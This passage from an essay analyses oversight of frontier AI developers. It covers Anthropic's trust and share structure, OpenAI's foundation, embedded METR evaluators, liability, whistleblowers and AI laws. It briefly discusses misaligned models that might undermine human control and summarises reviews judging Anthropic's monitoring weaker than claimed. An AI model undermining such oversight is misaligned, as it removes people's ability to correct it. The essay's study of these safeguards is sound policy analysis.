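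The legal form therefore protects directors who want to refuse, but it does much less to make them refuse. Suppose a release is worth 10 to shareholders and would do other people an expected harm of 15. If directors give other people's interests a weight of β and shareholders' interests a weight of 1 − β, they will delay the release when 15β > 10(1 − β), that is, when β is above 0.4. A board with a β of 0.3 would release and one with a β of 0.5 would wait, and both could say they had balanced the two interests.

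A public purpose is also much harder to measure than profit. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) assesses the company's progress on five goals, from solving the technical problems of AI safety to sharing AI's benefits widely. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, writes in the foreword that she wouldn't expect anyone to take that progress "on faith". But Anthropic chose the goals and wrote the assessment, except for a closing commentary by the trust that oversees the company. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that the real test will come if the public benefit "becomes costly".

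### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), gives the company's purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors.

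Neither the trust's special share nor the founders' carries any right to profits. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that public investors split the remaining 49.9 percent of the general votes, however many shares they buy. Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google hold shares with no vote except where the law requires one. Employees hold a separate class of share that lets them vote on a few specified matters.

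This protects the company from impatient investors, but the founders still have money at stake. Lichtenberg reports that each of them also owns about 240 million ordinary shares, roughly 1.4 percent of the company. In October, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* put the expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, which would make each founder's holding worth about $21 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80 percent, which would leave each with about $4 billion. If a delay reduced the share price by 10 percent, that remainder would fall by about $400 million.

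The founders' control has limits. If most of them can't agree on how to use their special share, its votes follow those of the public shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. KSL reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes it harder to take over the board quickly.

The trust has limits too. A large enough majority of shareholders could amend its terms without the trustees' consent, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), an account by people who helped design it. They called this a "failsafe" against the trustees, and the required majority was to grow over time. After reading the 2026 prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

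That power could rescue the company from foolish or corrupt trustees, but it could also defeat trustees who were right about a danger. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had to revolt to get their chief executive back, whereas Anthropic employees who sided with the founders against the trust could use their votes.

Even the trust's majority on the board can be fragile. The LessWrong writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that one of the trust's four board seats was empty in early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. When all the seats are full, the trust's directors can outvote the other three only if all four agree. If each were independently 90 percent likely to oppose a dangerous release, the chance that all four would oppose it would be 66 percent.

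Outsiders have few ways to make the trustees do their job. Sharma (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* that public shareholders can sue to enforce the trust's terms only if they have held at least 10 percent of the relevant voting power for a year. If the shares carrying that voting power made up half of a $1.5 trillion company, the shareholders would need to hold $75 billion of them. The company, the trustees and the founders' group can also enforce the terms, but an outsider might want to sue those same parties.

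Anthropic's trustees have no authority over the company's daily management or strategy, according to its prospectus, so they influence it mainly by choosing directors (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether the resulting plan can go ahead.

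An exception applies if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' systems are already creating the risk. Both the board and the trust must then approve the risk report. This puts a check on the excuse that competition makes most tempting. But somebody has to recognise that the company is relying on that argument, and Sharma asks who makes sure the company gets both approvals before a release.

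### Can disinterested trustees replace good character?

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people to oversee such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which could preserve the company's purpose or make the trustees less independent.

Tallarita explains why this gamble is so hard to avoid. A contract could forbid an AI company from selling certain assets or giving its executives stock options, but it cannot specify whom to appoint as chief executive, when to dismiss that person, or how to balance safety and business in a situation nobody foresaw. The board needs discretion to make these decisions, so the company's purpose depends partly on the directors' character, which is "hardly legible from the outside".

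Writing about Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Tallarita proposes giving outsiders both the power to enforce the company's promises and a strong incentive to use it, as Madison wanted rival ambitions to check each other. Musk, a former funder of OpenAI, accused it of abandoning its mission. He had the ambition, but a jury ruled against him in May 2026.

Anthropic's trust partly answers Tallarita, because it changes the trustees' incentives as well as relying on their character. Anthropic (2026) says the trustees are independent of its management and investors and own none of its shares. In the running case, the head gains 10 from an early release, so without a penalty the head will wait only if they value safety at 10 or more. A trustee gains nothing from the release. If a trustee loses 1 in time and unpleasantness by opposing it, one who values safety at just over 1 will still oppose it. It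 is much easier to find five people like that than one person who would give up 10.

But a selfish trustee would have no reason to act. The trustees reportedly earn hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and loops quotes Anthropic as saying that they serve one-year terms and elect future trustees. A trustee who annoyed the others might therefore lose the position. Trustees can also be independent of investors without being independent of the founders, whom they may admire or hope to work with again.

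Trustees also need relevant knowledge. At the time of the prospectus, the four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety. These trustees may be excellent at judging whether managers are honest, but they would need help to interpret a strange test result.

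Other critics think the trustees have too much power. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) objects that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from profit-seeking investors and then let "self-appointed" people decide how much profit to sacrifice. This is a fair warning to investors. The public would have less reason to object if the sacrifice prevented a disaster, but it didn't choose these people either.

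### The two companies compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Selection** | The Foundation appoints every company director | The trust fills its own seats and chooses four directors; the founders' votes normally decide the other three |
| **Financial interests** | The Foundation owns 26 percent of the company | Trustees own no shares; each founder owns about 1.4 percent |
| **Information** | Many directors sit on both boards, and one Foundation director observes the company's board | The trust must review some risk reports |
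| **Power to remove** | The Foundation can remove any director | The trust can remove the directors it chose |
| **Power to halt** | The Foundation's safety committee can stop a release | The trust has no general power to stop a release, but some risk reports need its approval |

OpenAI's safety committee has clearer power to stop a release than Anthropic's trustees do, but the trustees have less to gain from allowing one. Some directors sit on both of OpenAI's boards, which may mean they know more about the company but also feel more responsible for its profits.

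The biggest weakness at either company may be that the committee or trust lacks information. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of hearing about a hidden test result, and a 70 percent chance of acting if it does. It will stop only 14 percent of such releases. Choosing braver members who always act would raise that to 20 percent, while keeping the same members but giving them a 60 percent chance of hearing about the result would raise it to 42 percent. Both companies disclose more about their structures than they once did. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still described the trust's terms as undisclosed four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus. But publishing a trust's rules doesn't inform its members of hidden test results.

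### What a real refusal would show

No outsider has yet seen OpenAI's safety committee or Anthropic's trust block a profitable release that the chief executive wanted. Management itself appears to have decided on the pauses and delays of 2026, so they don't show whether anyone else can overrule it.

A refusal would be strong evidence that a company's safeguards work. Suppose the safeguards are equally likely to be genuine or decorative, and that genuine ones would stop 80 percent of dangerous releases and decorative ones only 5 percent. If we learn that they stopped a dangerous release, the chance that they are genuine rises from 50 to 94 percent.

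A year without a refusal is much weaker evidence. If a dangerous release has only a 10 percent chance of coming up during the year, seeing no refusal lowers the chance that the safeguards are genuine only from 50 to 48 percent. Genuine safeguards may also have deterred the head from proposing a dangerous release, leaving nothing to refuse.

The refusal would have to be expensive, since a company could easily let its trustees delay a minor product. Sharma suggests that before approving a launch, boards should ask the chief financial officer to model a 90-day delay, the time the two engineers in the running case need. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion. If the delay cost Anthropic 25 percent of that revenue, it would lose $4.2 billion, or about 3 percent of its cash.

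Anthropic could survive that, but its other obligations might make the delay more costly. Mowshowitz estimates that it has committed about $800 billion to computing power, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. If the delay made Anthropic miss those targets, it could cost the company much more than the lost sales.

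It would also matter who refused the release. If trustees without shares blocked it, that would be better evidence for the structure than for exceptional character, because they would have given up little. A founder's refusal would reveal more about character, because a founder could lose hundreds of millions of dollars. In either case, the decision would have to withstand the reaction of employees and investors until the tests were finished, whereas the OpenAI board's 2023 decision to remove Sam Altman as chief executive lasted four days.

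## What outside rules can add for AI developers

A government can change the head's decision without the support of the company's staff and investors, which OpenAI's board failed to win in 2023. In the inequality m + pF ≥ g, audits raise p, the chance that somebody discovers a hidden danger, and fines and lawsuits raise F, the penalty. A speed limit that applies to every developer lowers g, because a company has less to gain by releasing early. Whistleblower protection makes it less risky for the two engineers to act on their consciences, and p rises if they speak up.

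### Evaluators who work inside the company

An ordinary auditor checks what a company hands over, whereas an embedded evaluator can look for things the company didn't mention. In the running case, outsiders would have a 1 percent chance of discovering the hidden test result, so a penalty of 20 adds only 0.2 to the head's own concern of 4. If embedded evaluators would have a 40 percent chance, the penalty adds 8, and the total of 12 is enough to make the head wait. A knave would still release unless the chance of discovery reached 50 percent.

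In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) explains that Anthropic can't veto the evaluators' conclusions but can make them remove certain sensitive details.

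Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few people and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. A bank supervisor works for an agency that can punish the bank, whereas METR can only publish, so F is the harm that bad publicity does to the company. Anthropic could also lower p again by ending the arrangement. That would look terrible, which gives METR some protection, but evaluators who want to keep their access have a reason to be gentle.

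Even a fearless evaluator may not know what to measure. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled method exists for telling whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies also make few claims about risk that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute. An accountant can compare a company's stated cash with its bank balance, but an AI evaluator often has to judge whether an argument is convincing.

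### What METR could and couldn't establish

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. The argument is a chain of eight claims. One is that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that is both widespread in its behaviour and unknown to the company. Another is that Anthropic would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm from such misalignment if it existed.

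METR published its assessment of this argument in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its training, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

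Reassurance based on limited capabilities weakens with each new model. The reviewers also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge its reasoning but couldn't check it against the company's records. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

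The less often a reviewer would miss a real danger, the more the public can learn from a favourable verdict. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the risk is high. If a reviewer calls a low risk low 95 percent of the time, but also calls a high risk low 60 percent of the time, a favourable verdict reduces that chance only to about 7 percent. If better access meant that the reviewer missed a high risk only 10 percent of the time, the same verdict would reduce it to about 1 percent.

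METR had more access for its next review, which covered the danger of AI systems speeding up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The public can't easily check this conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a good reason, but a company with something to hide would give the same one.

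Outside review can still catch ordinary mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it found that the company had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

### Damages for disasters that didn't happen

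Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, so in principle a selfish company will take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. This stops working when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a release has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, an expected harm of $1 billion. A company worth $100 billion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is only $100 million, and its owners will ignore the other $900 million. If the disaster also destroys the courts, there will be no way to make the company pay anything.

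The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He wants courts to charge for the risk of an unpayable disaster when the same kind of failure causes a smaller accident. Suppose the release also has a one-in-ten chance of causing a $50 million accident. A court that heard the smaller case would award the $50 million, plus punitive damages of

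$900 million / 0.1 = $9 billion

The company can afford this. Before the release, it would face a 10 percent chance of paying the extra $9 billion, which adds the missing $900 million to its expected cost. Weil would award more when the precautions that could have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the large risk. He would also make developers strictly liable for some harms, so that victims needn't prove carelessness. Developers would have to carry insurance, which would give insurers their own reason to inspect them.

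The calculation requires estimating the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened, which Anthropic and METR found so hard. The punitive damages in the example are also 180 times the compensation, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. A company that feared a $9 billion award would try to settle small accidents quietly or hide them, whereas aviation's reporting system worked by making it safe to admit mistakes. If the first accident is the disaster, there will have been no smaller case in which a court could award these damages.

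### Why penalties need cheap checking

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, modelled how penalties interact with the cost of checking. In their model, a user deals with a developer repeatedly and trusts the developer to the extent that the user stops checking. The developer earns b from each use and chooses either to pay c for safety or to risk a penalty of v. If users never check, safety pays only when v is greater than c. If users check every time and leave after the first unsafe result, an unsafe developer earns money in only one of r rounds, so safety pays when

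b − c > (b − v) / r

With b = 4, c = 0.5 and ten rounds, a safe developer earns 3.5 a round. Even if the penalty is only 0.1, an unsafe developer whose users check earns 0.39 a round. But if users don't check, the unsafe developer earns 3.9 a round, more than the safe one.

Checking also has a cost for users, and once developers are behaving well, users do better if they skip it. When Bashir and colleagues simulated this with the penalty of 0.1, developers stayed safe if the cost of checking was low. At a cost of 0.5, users grew trusting, developers exploited them, users became watchful again, and the cycle repeated. At a cost of 1, users eventually abandoned the technology and developers remained unsafe. A penalty above 0.5 can make safe behaviour stable, but a population in which nobody trusts or uses AI can also be stable.

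In the model, anyone who checks learns right away whether a system is safe, and whoever bears the harm can stop using it. Both assumptions are optimistic, because customers can't discover a hidden test result by using the product, and bystanders can be harmed by a product they don't use. For such dangers, people need an evaluator to check for them. The penalty v falls on every unsafe developer whose product people use, so it corresponds to the expected fine pF (the chance of being caught times the fine) rather than the fine F itself. If a government sets a fine of 1 but catches only one unsafe developer in ten, v is 0.1.

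### Slowing everyone at once

A limit on pace that applied to all developers would help even a well-meaning head. A rival's launch raised the gain from releasing now from 10 to 15, but if the rival also had to wait, the gain would return to 10 and a penalty of 40 would again be enough to deter release. The limit might also raise m, because the head could no longer argue that the rival would cause the same harm anyway.

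A limit on AI development can raise the reward for cheating. If four of five developers wait three months, the fifth could have the market to itself for that time. Regulators therefore need to be able to observe what they limit. Very large training runs are hard to hide because they use so many chips and so much electricity, but improvements in software leave no such trace. Regulators may also be unable to enforce the limit on developers abroad. Companies that agree among themselves to slow down could break competition law.

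Calls for a limit on AI development are no substitute for an actual limit. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that METR found in November that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as the year before, although Amodei had been asking the industry to slow down. We would expect this from a company that would slow down only if its competitors did, but equally from one that was being hypocritical.

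### Making it safer to speak up

The two engineers face an inequality of their own. Suppose one of them values preventing the harm at 4, and going to a regulator carries a 50 percent chance of losing a job and shares worth 12. The expected loss is 6, so the engineer keeps quiet. If legal protection halves the chance of retaliation, the expected loss falls to 3 and the engineer talks. If each engineer independently has a 50 percent chance of talking, the head faces a 75 percent chance of exposure, so the value the engineers place on preventing harm (their m) helps determine the head's chance of exposure (p).

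In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreements also forbade people to mention that the agreements existed. According to Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left, although this could have cost him $2 million. After the story came out, OpenAI dropped the terms, and Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares.

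Kokotajlo's refusal to sign is good evidence of character, since he didn't know he would keep his shares. But very few people will speak out if they have to risk $2 million to do it. A threat can also work without being carried out, and we can't count the former employees who signed and said nothing.

Traditional whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, but releasing a system despite a suspicious test result may be legal. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, also protects employees responsible for safety who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" of catastrophe. They can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The biggest AI developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company.

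The two engineers might still hesitate, because they have seen behaviour they can't explain and may not be able to call the danger specific. A lawsuit over a dismissal can take years, and other AI companies may not want to hire someone who won one. American securities law also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money the government collects in large cases, which would appeal even to a selfish engineer. A similar reward for AI would work only if there were large fines to share, and it would tempt some people to report weak suspicions or wait until the harm had grown.

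### The laws and the bills

SB 53 applies to the developers of the most powerful models and places most of its duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for those powerful enough to pose "systemic risk". The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

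| | Main safety duties | Largest fine | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53 (California)** | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report serious incidents, usually within 15 days | $1 million per violation | None |
| **RAISE Act (New York)** | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |
| **EU AI Act (systemic-risk models)** | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

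California's fine is tiny compared with the gain from a major release. At its revenue in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The law does more by making promises enforceable, since a large developer that doesn't follow its own published framework violates the law. But the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it. The European fine is a more serious threat, since it could reach $1.8 billion for a company with $60 billion in annual revenue.

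Congress has considered several bills. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring developers to submit advanced systems to federal testing before release, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that didn't. Another bill from that year would protect AI whistleblowers nationally. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

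Amodei wants federal rules too, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he takes the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. Qualified outsiders would test powerful models for dangers in four areas: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block models with unacceptable risks, subject to safeguards against political favouritism. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why a company might want such safeguards.

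In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would need no licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers it stronger in some ways than a rival proposal, the Frontier Act, and weaker in others. Because it would override some state laws, Mowshowitz does not consider it clearly better than passing nothing.

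The leaked standard would be useless in the running case because nobody could prove to a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The engineers need three months just to find out whether there is any danger. An aircraft maker has to show that a new plane is safe before it can carry passengers, so nobody has to prove that it is about to crash. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

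In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for legislation:

1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. Models must undergo testing and auditing.
3. Companies must admit embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever better successors by themselves.
5. Government and industry must control the pace of the most advanced AI.

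Risk assessments, audits and evaluators would mainly raise p, while the two limits on speed would lower g. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. He writes that Anthropic has begun to follow the principles voluntarily and hopes to formalise these steps over time. It has published its risk reports, given METR access and, as Cotra notes, slowed some of its training to improve safety. The evaluators come closest to a real constraint because they can tell the public things Anthropic would rather keep private. The best argument for putting these practices into law is that Anthropic could abandon any of them next year.

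### When companies propose their own rules

Many people suspect that AI companies warn about catastrophe to get rules that keep out competitors. This would be a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. The suspicion is plausible because compliance can burden small companies more than large ones. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 20 percent for one that takes in $100 million. A company that already pays for embedded evaluators would also lose little if the law forced its rivals to do the same.

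Scott Alexander thinks the suspicion is clearly wrong about the warnings themselves. He argues that experts with no stake in the big companies are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the danger, and Kokotajlo and Coxon also gave up jobs at AI companies. Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, before he worked in technology, and by 2017 he was publicly worrying about an arms race between developers.

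His evidence makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the danger to sell products, but we can learn much less from it about the rules they propose. Someone who sincerely fears a catastrophe and believes his own company is the most careful will easily persuade himself that a law that suits the company is also good for the world. The leaked bill is a better test than Amodei's views in 2013, because it deals with what the government could do to Anthropic.

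A rule can still be good when a company supports it out of self-interest. A company that has already paid for good safeguards has a selfish reason to want them made compulsory, and everybody else may benefit. SB 53 limits the harm to small competitors by exempting them from most of its duties. Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger version of that law than the one that passed, when supporting regulation was politically risky. Clauses that limit what a regulator could do to the company that drafted them deserve the most suspicion.

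Evaluators raise a similar problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules on independence would probably disqualify METR, since accountants generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic, which is some evidence that it isn't too lenient with AI companies. It has also agreed each time that the risk was low, though those assessments may have been correct.

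Few people can evaluate AI systems, and many of them know each other, so a complete ban on social ties might leave no competent evaluators. Who chooses the evaluator matters more. Suppose each of five firms would wrongly approve a dangerous model 20 percent of the time, independently of the others. A company that could try all five and publish the most favorable verdict would get a dangerous model approved 67 percent of the time. If a regulator picked the firm, the figure would stay at 20 percent. Licensing could also help by letting the regulator remove firms that approve everything.

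Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot study behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked at the danger from AI agents inside the companies. An evaluator with several clients has less to fear from losing one. But all four took part voluntarily, and a more careless company might refuse, as most banks did when researchers asked to test their staff's honesty.

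### What each position would ask of a regulator

Someone designing rules for knaves would want a regulator that doesn't depend on a company's goodwill. The regulator would choose the evaluators, send them in without an invitation and require its own approval before a release, because no believable fine deters a knave who expects to be caught only one time in a hundred. The regulator's officials might be knaves too, so courts, legislators and rival agencies would need to be able to expose them. The designer would accept that this system would cause some pointless delays.

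People who rely on character would first ask who works for the regulator. When nobody understands a test result, an official has to use judgement, and may have to choose between a three-month delay that costs billions and a small chance of something terrible. People who rely on character would therefore look for officials who had used discretion well before, pay them enough to live on but not enough to attract the greedy, and keep them from moving straight to a company they had overseen. They would also worry that detailed rules would lead officials and engineers to stop thinking once they had completed the checklist.

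A regulator that combined the two would be strict about releases and more flexible about everything else. It would demand evidence of safety before a release from every developer, whatever its reputation, and use the enforcement pyramid for late reports and missing records. A company that quickly admitted an honest mistake would get help rather than a fine. The regulator would also ask the engineers which checks were worth doing, because they know and are more likely to take a rule seriously if they helped write it.

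These regulators would differ in how much discretion they had and how gently they used it. But all three positions require someone outside the company to see the test results before a release and have the power to delay it. They also require that the two engineers can reach that person without ruining themselves. Someone who designs rules for knaves wants this because the head may be a knave, and someone who relies on character wants it because a good official can't act on a danger nobody has reported. None of the laws in California, New York or the European Union yet requires developers to get outside approval before releasing a model.
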